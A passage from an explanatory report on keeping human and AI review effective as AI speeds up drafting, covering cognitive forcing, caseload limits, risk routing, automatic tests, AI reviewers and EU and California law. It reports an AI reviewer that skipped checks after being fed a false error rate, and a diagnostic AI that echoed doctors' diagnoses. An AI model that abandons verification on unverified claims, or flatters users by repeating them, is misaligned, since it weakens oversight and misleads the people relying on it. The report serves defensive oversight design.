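Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies forcing also made people reject some good advice. Accuracy on meals with correct advice fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, calculated from the published averages. That fall may be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing would reduce the total number of right answers whenever the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. An organisation might still want forcing if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

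Participants found the forcing versions more complex. When the AI was wrong, they also did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. An office that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer may therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through. The benefit of the forcing versions was clearest among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some containing a deliberate error. Before their final verdict, some had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to imagine a key step failing, some did both, and the rest clicked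 to proceed. None of the prompted groups accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than the group that just clicked. People who identified assumptions had the best raw scores, but they did worse than the group with no prompt after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, so this result is weak support for adding a prompt to every case.

Giving their own answer first did not clearly help doctors either. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 per cent. That three-point difference could easily be chance, and so could the extra minute per case that answering first took. The AI alone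 scored about 90 per cent, so the trial shows little about which order is safer when the AI is wrong. The Milan mammography experiment tested that and found almost no difference. Even so, according to AuntMinnieEurope, a safer process may require radiologists to read each image unaided and write down their impression before they see the AI's.

The trial also found that the AI tended to repeat the doctor's diagnoses when it received them along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time if it had seen them and 3 per cent if it had not. A doctor could mistake this repetition for a second opinion. Designers can easily avoid the problem by having the software produce its own answer before it receives the doctor's, and reveal it afterwards.

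Reviewers should record what they would do next as well as what they think they see. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified 73 per cent of breast findings correctly when the AI's risk estimate was right and 62 per cent when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. They chose the right next step for 84 per cent of patients when the estimate was right and 67 per cent when it was wrong, which is a clearer drop. Greater confidence is also weak evidence that a reviewer's judgement is correct. When trainees in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* kept their original rating but changed how sure they were of it, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

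Having staff write down a first answer is useful even if it does not improve the decision. If the office later establishes the right answers, it can count how often staff switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right, which an ordinary approval does not show. The office can collect first answers for only a sample of cases, so that most cases go through without the extra step.

Rewards can also make people more careful. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying they did not know. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. When right answers were rewarded and wrong ones penalised, participants followed the AI less and admitted ignorance more often,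 though still far less often than people without AI. An office could apply this by letting reviewers refer a doubtful case to a colleague without counting it against their output.

### Limiting the load and choosing what to read

US federal rules have long limited how fast people may check cervical smears under a microscope. One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which leaves an average of just under five minutes per slide. The laboratory must also set a personal limit based on each examiner's performance and have someone re-examine at least a tenth of the cases judged normal. The second examination matters because a limit gives examiners time to read carefully but doesn't ensure that they do.

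A cap on each reviewer's cases does not reduce the number that arrive. If 45 cases a day reach a reviewer with a limit of 30, the other 15 must go to someone else, wait or pass unread, and managers should decide which before the queue forms. They can also reduce the number of cases coming in. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, mention that in January 2026 cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after low-quality AI-written reports had been taking up its maintainers' time. This protects their time, but it may also discourage someone who has found a real flaw from reporting it.

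Limits can fail if the task is tedious. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked experts in psychology and computer science to check 82 exam answers that an AI had marked. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or to focus on students close to a grade boundary, where one wrong mark could change the result.

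Routing applies the same idea to a whole process by sending the riskiest cases to people, as the MASAI trial did with second readings of mammograms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and an office has time to review only 200 thoroughly, catching 80 per cent of the errors in those 200. The table shows how much the result depends on the risk score used to select the drafts for review.

| How the office chooses 200 drafts | Wrong drafts among them | Caught | Escaped |
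|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 8 | 42 |
| With a good risk score | 40 | 32 | 18 |
| With a weak risk score | 20 | 16 | 34 |

Reviewing all 1,000 drafts equally well would let only ten errors escape, so even a good score does not fully make up for the missing reviewers. Staff may not notice that a score is weak, because they keep finding errors in the drafts they receive. The office can detect this by auditing a random sample of the 800 unread drafts, of which about 1.3 per cent are wrong with the good score and 3.8 per cent with the weak one. A score based on the drafting software's own confidence is especially risky, because drafts that are wrong but rated with high confidence will go unread.

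*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, has proposed this kind of routing. In a study by his team, AI assistance did not improve the average accuracy of 227 radiologists, who gave its advice too little weight. He suggests that the AI read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. This would use the AI's strengths better than showing its advice on every scan. But no doctor would see the cases where the AI is confident and wrong, whereas in MASAI a radiologist still looked at every image.

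A visible risk label can also change how people read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists whose worklist showed which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. The software offered a separate list of these for faster reading, and some radiologists read all of them before switching to another program for the rest. People are more likely to miss rare targets in long runs of images that are nearly always healthy. A screening service could mix some higher-risk images into the list, or hide the tag until the radiologist has given a first opinion.

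Routing may also shift work to a later step. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. The change halved the number of independent readings without reducing cancer detection, but 38 per cent more cases needed arbitration, in which radiologists settle a disagreement. A hospital that counted only the readings would overstate the time it saved.

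### Drafts that are quick to check

People are more likely to check a machine's answer if checking is easier than doing the task themselves. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when this was the case. It also cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, including wrong ones. A fluent explanation can therefore make an error more convincing, while a link to, say, the relevant line of a payslip lets the reviewer check the claim.

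Suppose a benefits letter contains eight figures, and finding each one in the file takes 90 seconds, so checking them all takes 12 minutes. If each figure instead links to the exact line it came from and takes 15 seconds to check, the reviewer needs two minutes. The reviewer is then more likely to check all eight, and the office still saves time. This is the difference between the summaries at the Disclosure and Barring Service, which cite a source for each point, and the asylum summaries in the Home Office pilot, which did not.

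The layout of a draft can also expose errors without any link. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer was allowed between one and nine look-ups per brief. It caught 89 per cent of the planted errors in which the draft used another company's figure, so that the same figure appeared twice on the page. It caught only 44 to 67 per cent of other kinds, such as transposed digits, which left no duplicate. Designers can create similar clues by showing last month's income next to this month's, or by printing a total beside the amounts that should add up to it.

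Links do not reveal omissions, such as a second payslip that the software overlooked. One remedy is to list the documents that the draft does not cite. A caseworker who sees a medical report on that list knows to open it, but the list will not include facts that nobody recorded.

### Tests, gradual release and a way back

Software companies usually run automatic tests before a person reviews a change. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, cite a study that found such tests in more than 90 per cent of the projects it examined on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The tests catch simple failures without using a reviewer's time, and they work as well on the thousandth change as on the first. A benefits office could automatically reject any letter whose total does not match the payslips. But a test finds only the errors its writer anticipated,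 and one based on a misunderstanding of the rules will let the same mistake through every time.

A failed test must also stop the process. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection blocks the next step. The review of the false gun alarm at Kenwood High School was only advisory in effect, because the safety team's cancellation did not stop the principal from calling the police. An organisation can test a gate by rejecting a harmless trial case and seeing whether it still goes through.

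Gradual release limits the harm when testing and review both miss an error. A company with 100,000 customers might give a new version to 1,000 of them and wait a day. If a fault affects one customer in 500, a full release would harm about 200, while the first stage harms about two and has an 86 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If the fault affects only one in 20,000, the first stage has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it. Gradual release therefore works well against common faults that people notice quickly, but it often misses rare or silent ones.

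The security company CrowdStrike began releasing one type of update in stages after a faulty one crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. An automatic check should have rejected the update, but the check was also faulty. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did little for the computers that had already crashed, many of which had to be repaired by hand.

Decisions about people are harder to release gradually, since someone has to be in the first group. An office can at least hold decision letters overnight and withdraw a faulty batch before anyone receives it. That would be reasonable for a refusal of benefits, but delaying an approval that someone needs to buy food would be a mistake.

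### Letting AI check AI

An AI reviewer can read every draft at any hour, so it seems an obvious answer to a shortage of human reviewers. Lijo's experiment tested one in 540 sessions with Anthropic's Claude models. The reviewer's instructions counted each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Looking up all nine figures in a brief therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were wrong (27 ÷ 600 minutes).

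When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. It checked nothing in three quarters of its reviews when the rate was 2 per cent, and checked every figure in all of them when the rate was 10 per cent or more. It almost never checked just a few figures, although a single look-up caught about a third of the errors.

When the AI reviewer was told that the drafter's error rate was 3 per cent instead of the true 30, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and so let errors through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. Based on the values in the reviewer's instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later trouble. In a third version, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3 per cent figure unverified but still checked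 nothing, and 17.5 per cent of the briefs went out with errors.

Skipping the check would have been sensible if the rate had been correct, so the fault lay in the false rate the reviewer was given. An organisation should therefore give an AI reviewer an error rate from its own audits, or none. Lijo cites another experiment in which removing misleading information about a code change restored an AI reviewer's ability to find errors, but warnings did not. His own experiment tested only one reviewer model, used planted errors, and does not show how people would respond to a false rate.

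AI review adds expense and delay even when it works. In another part of the experiment, the reviewer received no information about the drafter. It checked every figure in 20 briefs and corrected nothing, because the cheaper model that wrote them had made no mistakes. Drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as having the more expensive model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

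On real projects, an AI reviewer may not reduce the human workload. Xu and colleagues compared 689 open-source maintainers who began using GitHub's AI reviewer with 1,902 who did not. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10 per cent more proposed changes and 14 per cent more comments on each one, or roughly a quarter more comments in total. People submitted many more changes in the first month, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, but later submitted fewer than in the comparison group. Submissions from automated accounts kept rising.

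With the AI reviewer, projects accepted changes from humans slightly faster and changes from automated accounts more slowly. Most of those accounts followed fixed rules, and AI agents accounted for under 2 per cent of all changes, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI-written code. Maintainers who adopted the reviewer may also have expected more work. Xu and colleagues measured workload and speed rather than the errors that got past review, so the AI could have improved the code while making its maintainers busier. But Kamalı and colleagues cite research in which reviewers with AI help found more minor problems and no more serious ones.

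A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and others, found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. This is evidence that models share blind spots when answering questions, but a model comparing a draft with its source might still notice an error it would have made itself. Lijo's experiment does not show whether this happens, because he planted the errors and the drafting model made none of its own.

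A person and a machine may complement each other better than two people do. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from AI rather than a colleague. But final accuracy was lower when AI read first (81 per cent, against 85 per cent when a colleague did), because the AI raised more false alarms. Replacing one reader with AI can make the second check more independent without making the whole process more accurate.

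The company that tripled its code changes had AI review most of them. It could test that review by planting errors in some changes and comparing what the AI catches with what its best human reviewers catch. It could also give the AI reviewer the original requirement and the changed code, but not the drafting model's explanation.

### When the law requires a human

A law that requires human review can stop managers from dropping a check to save money, but it may also lead reviewers to sign off on decisions without examining them. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. The person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which an exhausted reviewer may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. Most laws cover the first two conditions better than the last two.

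Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties start in December 2027 for uses such as deciding benefits or asylum claims, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

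The Act requires that a reviewer be able to understand and overrule the system, so a signature alone is not enough. But it sets no minimum time per case or required detection rate, and it does not specify which documents the reviewer must open. An agency could buy well-designed software and train its staff, but then give them too many cases to use the software or their training properly. A regulator could argue that this is not effective oversight, and the argument would be stronger with figures on workload and missed errors.

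Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, such as facial recognition cameras. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. The arrests of Robert Williams and Angela Lipps showed that even two people are a weak check if both compare the same faces.

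In December 2023, the EU's highest court dealt with a different way of avoiding scrutiny. The German company SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and a lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

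By that reasoning, a decision can still count as automated even if a person handles the last step. The court did not say how much independent examination would be enough, so a company may not know whether its review is sufficient to avoid the restriction. The law also allows some fully automated decisions, for example with a person's explicit consent, as long as that person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. This leaves much of the burden of seeking review on the affected person, and few people appeal.

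California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may make that decision, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Medicare's WISeR pilot also requires a qualified clinician to review refusals, but California's law specifies what the clinician must consider.

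A doctor who signs a batch of refusals without opening a file would plainly break the California rule, and a log of opened documents could help prove it. It would be harder to catch a doctor who opens each file for ten seconds. The law does not limit how many cases a doctor can review in a day or stop an insurer from favouring doctors who refuse more. Regulators would learn more from a blind audit of refusals than from checking that each one has a doctor's name on it.

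### Choosing safeguards for each weakness

No single safeguard addresses all six ways a faster process can lose its checks. The table lists the measures that best fit each one.

| How scrutiny is lost | Safeguards that fit | How they can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts arrive faster than people can read them | Limits on intake and caseload, automatic tests, routing by risk | Cases wait, or risky ones go unread |
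| Approving takes less reading than writing | Links to the evidence and a list of unused documents | Nobody recorded the missing fact |
| People trust the machine too much | An audited error rate, and a recorded first judgement in selected cases | The rate goes out of date, or people switch to the machine's answer anyway |
| Errors become rare | Seeded errors and automatic tests | The planted errors are too easy, or the tests cover only known faults |
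| The second check copies the first | Hiding the first verdict and using a different method or source | Both checks miss the same hard cases |
| Managers count output | Blind audits that managers do not control, and legal duties that specify what to examine | Nobody acts on the audit or enforces the law |

The order in which an organisation introduces these measures also matters. Suppose a reviewer takes ten minutes per draft and 5.7 drafts arrive each hour, which fills 95 per cent of the reviewer's time. If managers require a written first judgement that takes one more minute, the load rises to about 105 per cent. The backlog then grows every day, and the reviewer will soon have to skim. If managers first add links that cut the review to eight minutes, the extra minute brings the load to about 86 per cent.
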